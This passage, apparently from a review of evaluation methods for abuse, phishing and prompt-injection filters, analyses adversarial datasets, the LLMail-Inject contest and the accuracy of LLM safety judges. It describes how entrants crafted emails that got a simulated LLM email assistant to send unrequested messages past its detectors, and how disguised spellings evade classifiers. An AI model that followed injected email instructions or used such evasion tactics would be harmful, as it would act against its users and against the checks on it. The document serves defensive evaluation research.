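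A more direct answer to Bowman and Dahl's objection is to keep the texts that failed to fool the target. Vidgen and colleagues kept them, and they made up 63% of the dataset, so the test still covered abilities that the target had already mastered. Kiela and colleagues also recommend testing on all the earlier rounds, on good fixed test sets, and on text that nobody wrote to fool a classifier. Developers then have to run old models on new texts. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an addition to the website that makes this easier, because developers upload the model itself instead of reporting a score.

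A test aimed at one filter is useful to someone who runs only that filter, because evaders will aim at it too. The unfairness of such a test matters when the same texts are used to choose between filters. Bowman and Dahl would accept contests that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems, which is also the best design for comparing resistance to evasion. Each filter would face its own attackers, with the same amount of time and the same feedback.

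### Disguised words from real posts

Paid writers have to imagine what an abuser would type. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead looked for spellings that people had already used. Their method, ANTHRO, works as follows:

1. It takes 18.3 million texts from nine sources likely to contain abuse, including Reddit, Wikipedia discussions and search queries.
2. It gives each word a code for its sound, treating symbols such as "@" as the letters they resemble. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" get the same code.
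3. For any given word, it retrieves the others that share its code and differ from it by only a few characters.

Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 spellings from text written by people. To see whether the spellings generated by earlier attacks are realistic, they generated every spelling that each of three such attacks could produce for about 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million news comments. They also used the collected spellings to attack classifiers on three abuse datasets, replacing influential words with whichever spelling most lowered the classifier's confidence in the right answer.

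| Spellings from | Found in news comments | Success on BERT | BERT, text cleaned | Success on RoBERTa | RoBERTa, text cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO (mined) | 55.7% | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 0.1% | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |

(The success rates are averages over the three datasets. The cleaning converts accented and lookalike letters to ordinary ones and then corrects the spelling.)

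Ordinary cleaning stops most of VIPER's attack with accented letters, but a developer who tested RoBERTa only with that attack would think the model defenceless. Such spellings are also very rare in real comments. The mined spellings were much harder to clean away, but they damaged BERT no more than TextBugger's invented typing errors did. They damaged RoBERTa more than those errors did, probably in part because only the mined spellings include changes of case. RoBERTa treats "democRATs" and "democrats" as different words, while this version of BERT does not. Converting everything to lower case before classification would have shown how much this mattered.

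The way an attacker uses the spellings matters at least as much as their source. On 200 toxic comments, Perspective's score fell from 95% to 82% when Le and colleagues replaced half of the words with mined spellings at random. It fell to 12% when an attack searched through the mined and TextBugger spellings for the most damaging ones. (The paper calls this score precision, but since every comment was toxic, it is presumably the share caught.)

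Defenders can collect spellings too. When Le and colleagues trained BERT on spellings from a separate collection of news comments, the success rate of the ANTHRO attack fell from 75% to about 35%.

A mined spelling may not be an attempt at evasion. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a searchable database of these spellings, counts an altered text whether or not it fools a classifier. People also stretch words for emphasis or write "repubLIEcans" as a joke. A collection made from published posts will also miss spellings that a site's filter blocked before anyone saw them.

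In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) turned the mined spellings into a fixed test set. They started with toxic comments from Civil Comments and discarded any that contained non-standard English words. In each remaining comment, they found the word that most affected a BERT classifier and replaced it with a mined spelling. Crowd workers then compared the altered and original comments. The researchers dropped comments where workers couldn't find the altered word or doubted that a person would write it, which left 1,339 of the 2,120 altered comments.

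Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones, and the next-best classifier caught 55.7% of the altered ones. Ye and colleagues changed only one word per comment and did not search for the most damaging spelling, so these figures are better evidence of how the classifiers handle ordinary disguised words than of how they would handle a persistent attacker. The test contains no harmless comments, so it can't measure false positives.

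The term "human-written" describes the spellings more accurately than the comments, because Ye and colleagues took disguised spellings that people had used elsewhere and inserted them into other people's comments. They had first discarded comments with non-standard words, which probably removed many that real users had disguised. They also favoured rare types of change, so the proportions in the test set don't show how common each type is in practice.

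### Public contests

In a contest, people attack a whole working system. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a simulated email assistant, built on a language model, that could read and send mail. Entrants wrote emails to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested. An entry succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant then sent exactly the required message. The contest therefore tested whether a message that evaded detection still achieved its sender's aim, which studies based on human ratings could only estimate.

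| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to February 2025 | March to April 2025 |
| New participants | 621 | 218 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Combinations of task, defence and model | 40 | 24 |

The 461,640 submissions contained 208,095 different texts. About 29,000 of these made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 of those also escaped detection. That success rate of 1.4% is a poor estimate of an attacker's chances. Failed attempts carried no penalty and participants averaged 550 submissions each, so the total includes many early drafts.

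The organisers explained how each defence worked and told entrants which steps of an attempt had succeeded, but withheld the assistant's instructions and the exact name of its sending tool. The entrants were therefore gray-box attackers with unusually detailed feedback. A criminal might get no response at all, or lose an account after a few tries.

The entrants had also chosen to take part in a security contest, for prize money and a place on a public leaderboard. Some prize-winners are co-authors of the paper, and its authors also include employees of the security companies Trend Micro and SK Shieldus. The entrants were probably more skilled than most people who send malicious email, but they did not have to deceive a victim or protect an income. The scoring also influenced what they tried, because it favoured harder tasks and early solutions.

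For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. This made the texts more varied, but real attackers have no reason to abandon a method that still works. The second-phase texts may therefore omit some of the most reliable attacks, much as a test written to fool one model omits the texts that model handles well.

Like AdvBench, the list of harmful instructions, the dataset has no harmless class. If a tester adds harmless texts from elsewhere, a classifier may be able to separate the two classes by their source. The organisers set the detectors to flag less than 5% of harmless texts, partly using 300 synthetic emails, and the rate in a working inbox might be very different.

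### Realism, cost, labels and age

| | Paid writers in rounds | Mined spellings | Public contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real attempts to fool a classifier, but invented posts | Real spellings, often moved into other people's comments | Real attacks on a simulated system |
| Main cost | Wages, which rise as the target improves | Access to large collections of posts | Prizes and a system that can take many attempts |
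| Labels | Human judgement, with frequent disagreement about subtle hate | The original comment's label, plus a check of the new spelling | An automatic record of whether the attack worked |
| What dates it | Retraining on the texts | New slang and better text cleaning | Publication of the attacks |

Wages are the easiest cost to compare. According to Kiela and colleagues, one ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two ordinary datasets of the same kind. Each successful deception also costs more as classifiers improve, because annotators need more attempts. In the hate-speech project, trained annotators earned £16 an hour, and the average number of texts needed to produce one error rose from 1.8 in the first round to 3.6 in the last. Tools such as *Dynatask* (2022), which helps other researchers set up tasks on the Dynabench website,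 can reduce the programming but not the annotators' work. Kiela and colleagues hope that such datasets will stay useful for longer and so justify the expense.

Paying more did not remove disagreement about labels. In the hate-speech project, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 in the second round but only 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two, when more of the hateful texts were subtle. From the second round, three to five people reviewed each original text that fooled the classifier, but the paper describes no similar review of those that didn't. If a writer chose the wrong label and the classifier predicted the same one, the mistake could stay in the dataset and count as a correct prediction. The TREC labelling method had the same weakness.

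The contest's organisers used a language model to label which failed entries were real attempts. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 198 correct. The record of successful attacks doesn't depend on these labels.

All three sources lose value once defenders can train on them. The first hate-speech classifier had a macro F1 of 44.8 on the texts written to fool it, while its successor, trained on other texts from the same round, scored 90.2 on them. Less than six weeks after the first phase of the email contest ended, the organisers were blocking paraphrases of attacks from that phase. Le and colleagues released their full list of spellings only case by case, to keep it from abusers. This may also keep the list useful for longer, but it makes their results harder for others to check. Of two other prompt-injection contests that Abdelnabi and colleagues mention, one did not release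 its dataset and the other released only part of a set labelled as lower quality.

Published examples can go out of date even if nobody collects them into a benchmark. In 2022, Ye and colleagues took four altered comments from earlier papers and resubmitted them to Perspective. The alterations had originally cut the comments' toxicity scores to between 0.07 and 0.27, but the same comments now scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four examples can't show how much Perspective had improved overall, but anyone still using them as a test would have missed whatever tricks had replaced them.

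## Machine-generated test sets and automatic judges

People are slow to write evasive texts, and real email is private. A language model can quickly write thousands of messages, including whole inboxes that contain no real person's email. Language models can also judge whether a rewritten message keeps its meaning or whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Using models for both tasks makes large tests affordable, but the tester then has to find out how often the generator and the judge are wrong.

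### Inventing an inbox

Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, have a language model invent people before it writes their mail:

1. The tester picks a country, and the model invents companies there, with products, clients and revenue.
2. For each company, the model invents employees with job titles, current projects, languages and hobbies.
3. For each employee, it writes ordinary emails and phishing emails that suit the person's role.

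One invented employee is a junior project coordinator at an automation firm in Modena. He receives an email in English about scheduling a call and one in Italian, supposedly from the firm's head of IT, asking him to verify his login details.

The resulting dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 emails in three languages, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini wrote both halves, so a classifier can't separate them just by telling machine-written text from human text. That would be a serious risk if people had written the legitimate emails. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy for a classifier that detects AI-generated phishing from stylistic features, such as the number of imperative verbs.

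An email in E-PhishLLM is labelled as phishing if the model was prompted to write phishing. Labelling this way takes no extra work, but the model may still write something harmless, so people need to check a sample. Pajola and colleagues had 30 people rate how convincing phishing emails were, from 1 to 5. The generated emails averaged 3.41, compared with 2.65 for the Nazario collection, 1.57 for SpamAssassin and 1.45 for Enron. Nazario is the fairer comparison because much of the unwanted mail in SpamAssassin and Enron is ordinary spam. The ratings show that the generated emails are well written, but not that they resemble what criminals now send. The raters saw none of the generated legitimate emails.

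### Rewriting real mail

In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) start from real messages instead. They labelled 3,000 emails from public datasets and 300 donated emails as phishing, spam or valid. A language model then rewrote each one six times, in three lengths and with either real or invented organisations. With the originals, this made 23,100 emails.

Each rewrite is given the same label as its original, so an error in the original's label is repeated in every rewrite. One "phishing" email from the Nazario collection was really an inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so all seven versions had the wrong label. Toth and colleagues found the error by examining emails for which a language model's classification differed from the label in every version, and they corrected it in the published dataset. This is an efficient way to look for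 label errors, but it can't reveal those where the model's classification is wrong in the same way.

The number of emails also overstates the amount of evidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro, given only the subject and body, was right on all seven versions of 61% of the originals and wrong on all seven versions of 14%. If every group of seven behaved this way, the 95% margin on its overall accuracy of 73% would be 1.5 points either way, as with 3,300 emails, not the 0.6 points that 23,100 separate emails would give. (Most of its errors were on spam, of which it caught only 29%. As the people who labelled the TREC corpus had found, the text often doesn't show whether a recipient wanted a message.)

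Rules for the generator can also reveal the label. Phishing rewrites had to use lookalike or invented web domains, while spam and valid rewrites could use official ones. Adding links, senders and attachment names raised Gemini's F1 for phishing from 0.94 to 0.96, but some of that gain may come from the rule. A detector that relied on this difference in domains would miss phishing sent from a hijacked company account.

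Generated texts also need a check for near-copies, because a language model given similar prompts tends to reuse phrases. The tester can compare the texts with one another and drop the closest matches. If the variants are deliberate, all versions of an original should stay together in either the training data or the test data.

### What caused the 40-point drop

Toth and colleagues cite E-PhishGen as showing that classifiers trained on older corpora lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on generated phishing. The original paper reports F1 scores and gives accuracy only in its online data. Several of the F1 drops exceed 40 points.

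| Training data | Logistic regression, same dataset | Logistic regression, generated emails | DistilBERT, same dataset | DistilBERT, generated emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS 2008 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Enron | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.91 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| TREC | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Chataut | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

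(DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The table uses one of the two versions of Enron and Ling-Spam in the study.)

The test used the 11,502 English emails, of which 5,996 were phishing, so flagging every email would give an F1 of 0.69. Few of the classifiers did better than that, and none exceeded 0.75 even after training on all eight older datasets. But F1 doesn't show what kind of mistakes they made. A filter that caught 45% of the phishing and flagged no legitimate mail would score only 0.62 but be far more useful than one that flagged everything.

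The Chataut row looks best because classifiers trained on that dataset, which is about 80% phishing, seem to have learned to flag nearly every email from other datasets. On each of the seven other older datasets, DistilBERT's F1 is within about 0.01 of the F1 from flagging every email.

The generated emails differ from the older ones in at least four ways: they are newer, a machine wrote them, they come from an unfamiliar source, and the unwanted class is phishing rather than mostly spam. An unfamiliar source can cause a large drop by itself. Logistic regression trained on SpamAssassin lost an average of 32 points of F1 on the other older datasets and 36 on the generated emails. Trained on CEAS, it lost 51 and 53. The generated emails made more difference to DistilBERT. Trained on TREC, it lost an average of 14 points on the other older datasets and 39 on the generated emails. These comparisons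 are rough because F1 also depends on the share of phishing in each dataset, but they suggest that much of the drop would have happened with any new collection.

Language models with no special training did much better than the older classifiers. Twelve of the 14 that Pajola and colleagues tried had an F1 of at least 0.8 on the generated emails, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 0.95. The emails therefore contained clear signs of phishing that the older classifiers didn't use. But phishing written by a language model may fit the patterns other models have learned more closely than real phishing does, which would make it easier for them to detect.

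To separate the effect of new tactics from that of generated style, researchers need four sets of emails: older and recent phishing, each in its original wording and as a machine rewrite. Comparing the originals would show the effect of age, and comparing each original with its rewrite would show the effect of style. Toth and colleagues' dataset has all four, though the recent part is small. Rewriting lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen-2.5-72B but raised Gemini's by up to two points, so generated style doesn't affect all detectors the same way. Toth and colleagues didn't test older kinds of classifier, and until someone does, the drop in E-PhishGen is weak evidence that phishing itself has changed.

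### Test sets that renew themselves

Neither project aimed its emails at a particular filter, so both test distribution shift rather than evasion. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's security lab, describes a content-moderation model and two test sets, one fixed and one changing. The fixed set contains established kinds of unwanted content in five categories. For the changing set, a program rewrites unwanted texts to get them past a model. The score is the share of rewrites that get past the model, multiplied by another language model's rating of how well they keep the original meaning.

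| Model | Fixed set, all five categories | Fixed set without spam | Changing set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 86.8 | 94.2 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.3 | 88.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 84.1 | 27.7 |
| Yuvion-8B | 82.8 | 93.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 81.1 | 34.4 |

The lab's headline figure of 94.2 for Yuvion-32B leaves out "spam and flooding", the most important category for someone choosing a spam filter. The lab explains that the labels in that category are unreliable because ordinary activity on shopping sites resembles spam. But Yuvion-32B scored only 57.2 there, compared with 75.7 for Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from.

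The smaller Yuvion model beats GPT-5.4 by almost four points on the fixed set without spam but does clearly worse on the changing set. A buyer who saw only the fixed score could choose the model that is easier to evade. The changing score is also ambiguous. A score of 20% could mean that a quarter of the rewrites got past the filter with a meaning score of 0.8, or that half got past with a meaning score of 0.4. Reporting the two numbers separately would distinguish a weak filter from a poor rewriting program.

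The same lab trained Yuvion, built both test sets and ran the comparison. It also trained the model on the kinds of disguised text that appear in the tests, such as text with words replaced by others that sound alike. This could help Yuvion even if no test text was in its training data. An outside group could use its own rewriting program to measure how much of Yuvion's lead remains.

Renewal makes a test harder to memorise, but it also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A fixed core of texts, kept secret and included in every version, can help to link them. In this invented example, two filters take different versions:

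| Filter and version | Core texts caught | New texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, January | 90% | 80% |
| Filter B, June | 90% | 70% |

The filters do equally well on the core, so June's new texts may be harder, but B may instead be worse at recognising new tricks. Running A on the June texts would show which is true. If A also catches 70%, the texts are harder, and if it catches 80%, B is weaker. Testers should keep old filters as well as old texts so that they can make this check. The core also has to stay secret, since a filter trained on it would do better there and make the new texts look harder than they are. With 300 core texts, the margin on a score of 90% is about three points either way, so a small core allows only a rough comparison between versions of the test set.

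### How often automatic judges are wrong

Yuvion's changing score depends on a language model's judgement of meaning, and many chatbot tests also use a language model to decide whether an attack produced a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four such judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers. The answers came from four language models given requests from HarmBench using five methods, one of which was asking directly. Two of the judges, LlamaGuard-3 and Aegis-Guard, are guard models, so the results also concern filters that screen a chatbot's output.

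People rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The rating measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The paper reports that 78% of the answers were harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The percentages must be swapped, making the harmful share 22%, because the paper also reports that higher ratings were less common.

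Another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called every one of these answers harmful, so people agreed with only 22% of its alarms in this sample.

The researchers drew a subset of 2,746 answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy varied with all three factors they examined:

- **Model:** On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for Gemma-27B.
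- **Attack:** For Llama's answers, the AUC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.
- **Topic:** Accuracy differed between topics and between individual requests. On the 41 requests that the judges handled best, their average accuracy was 70%, compared with 57% overall (or 53%, according to a caption).

The researchers offer those 41 requests as a more reliable benchmark. The 70% is probably optimistic, because they chose the requests using the same verdicts. Leaving out hard topics also narrows what the benchmark covers.

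"Coin flip" describes the judges' accuracy on difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already screened out the plain refusals, which judges usually recognise. If 95% of answers were plain refusals, a judge that got 99% of those right and guessed on the rest would still be about 97% accurate overall. The judges could therefore produce these results and still agree closely with people in an ordinary validation test. But the attack success rate depends heavily on the difficult answers, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that rate is right.

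### How false positives inflate attack success

Suppose an attack produces 100 answers, 10 of them harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful answers and 9 harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 18%, although the true rate is 10%.

The judge's false positives inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack gets many attempts and a single flag counts as success. If the judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts each. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterward.

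A judge that approves invalid rewrites inflates the measured evasion rate of a spam filter in the same way.

### Safeguards that researchers have tried

The most direct safeguard is to have people rate a sample of the judge's verdicts. One study collected 6,642 ratings, mostly from hired raters who had passed a ten-question test. The researchers reviewed 90 of the ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. To save money, they had people rate only answers StrongREJECT had flagged, so they couldn't measure how many harmful answers it missed. A sample used to correct a success rate should also include answers the judge did not flag.

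The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that the attack worked after one flag, and a 92% chance that it worked at least once after ten. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real gain would be smaller.

Using judges from different model families should help if they make different mistakes, but the four judges in the study often made the same ones. When all the others were wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The study shows that a panel's agreement can't replace human ratings, though it isn't a clean test of different families because at least two of the judges were built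 on Llama models.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the final score. Let m be the measured success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and p the share of harmless answers that it flags. The estimated true rate is

r = (m − p) / (t − p)

In the example above, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. Multiplying by precision, as the researchers did, gives 9%, because that method leaves out the harmful answer the judge missed.

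The correction depends on accurate estimates of t and p. If the 10% false positive rate comes from 200 human-rated answers, its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 14%, and the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 14%. The tester should report that range and estimate the error rates again for each attack and model, since they can change with both. If the judge is close to chance, the range is too wide to be useful. For example, when t is 55% and p is 45%, an error of three points in m changes the estimate by 30 points.
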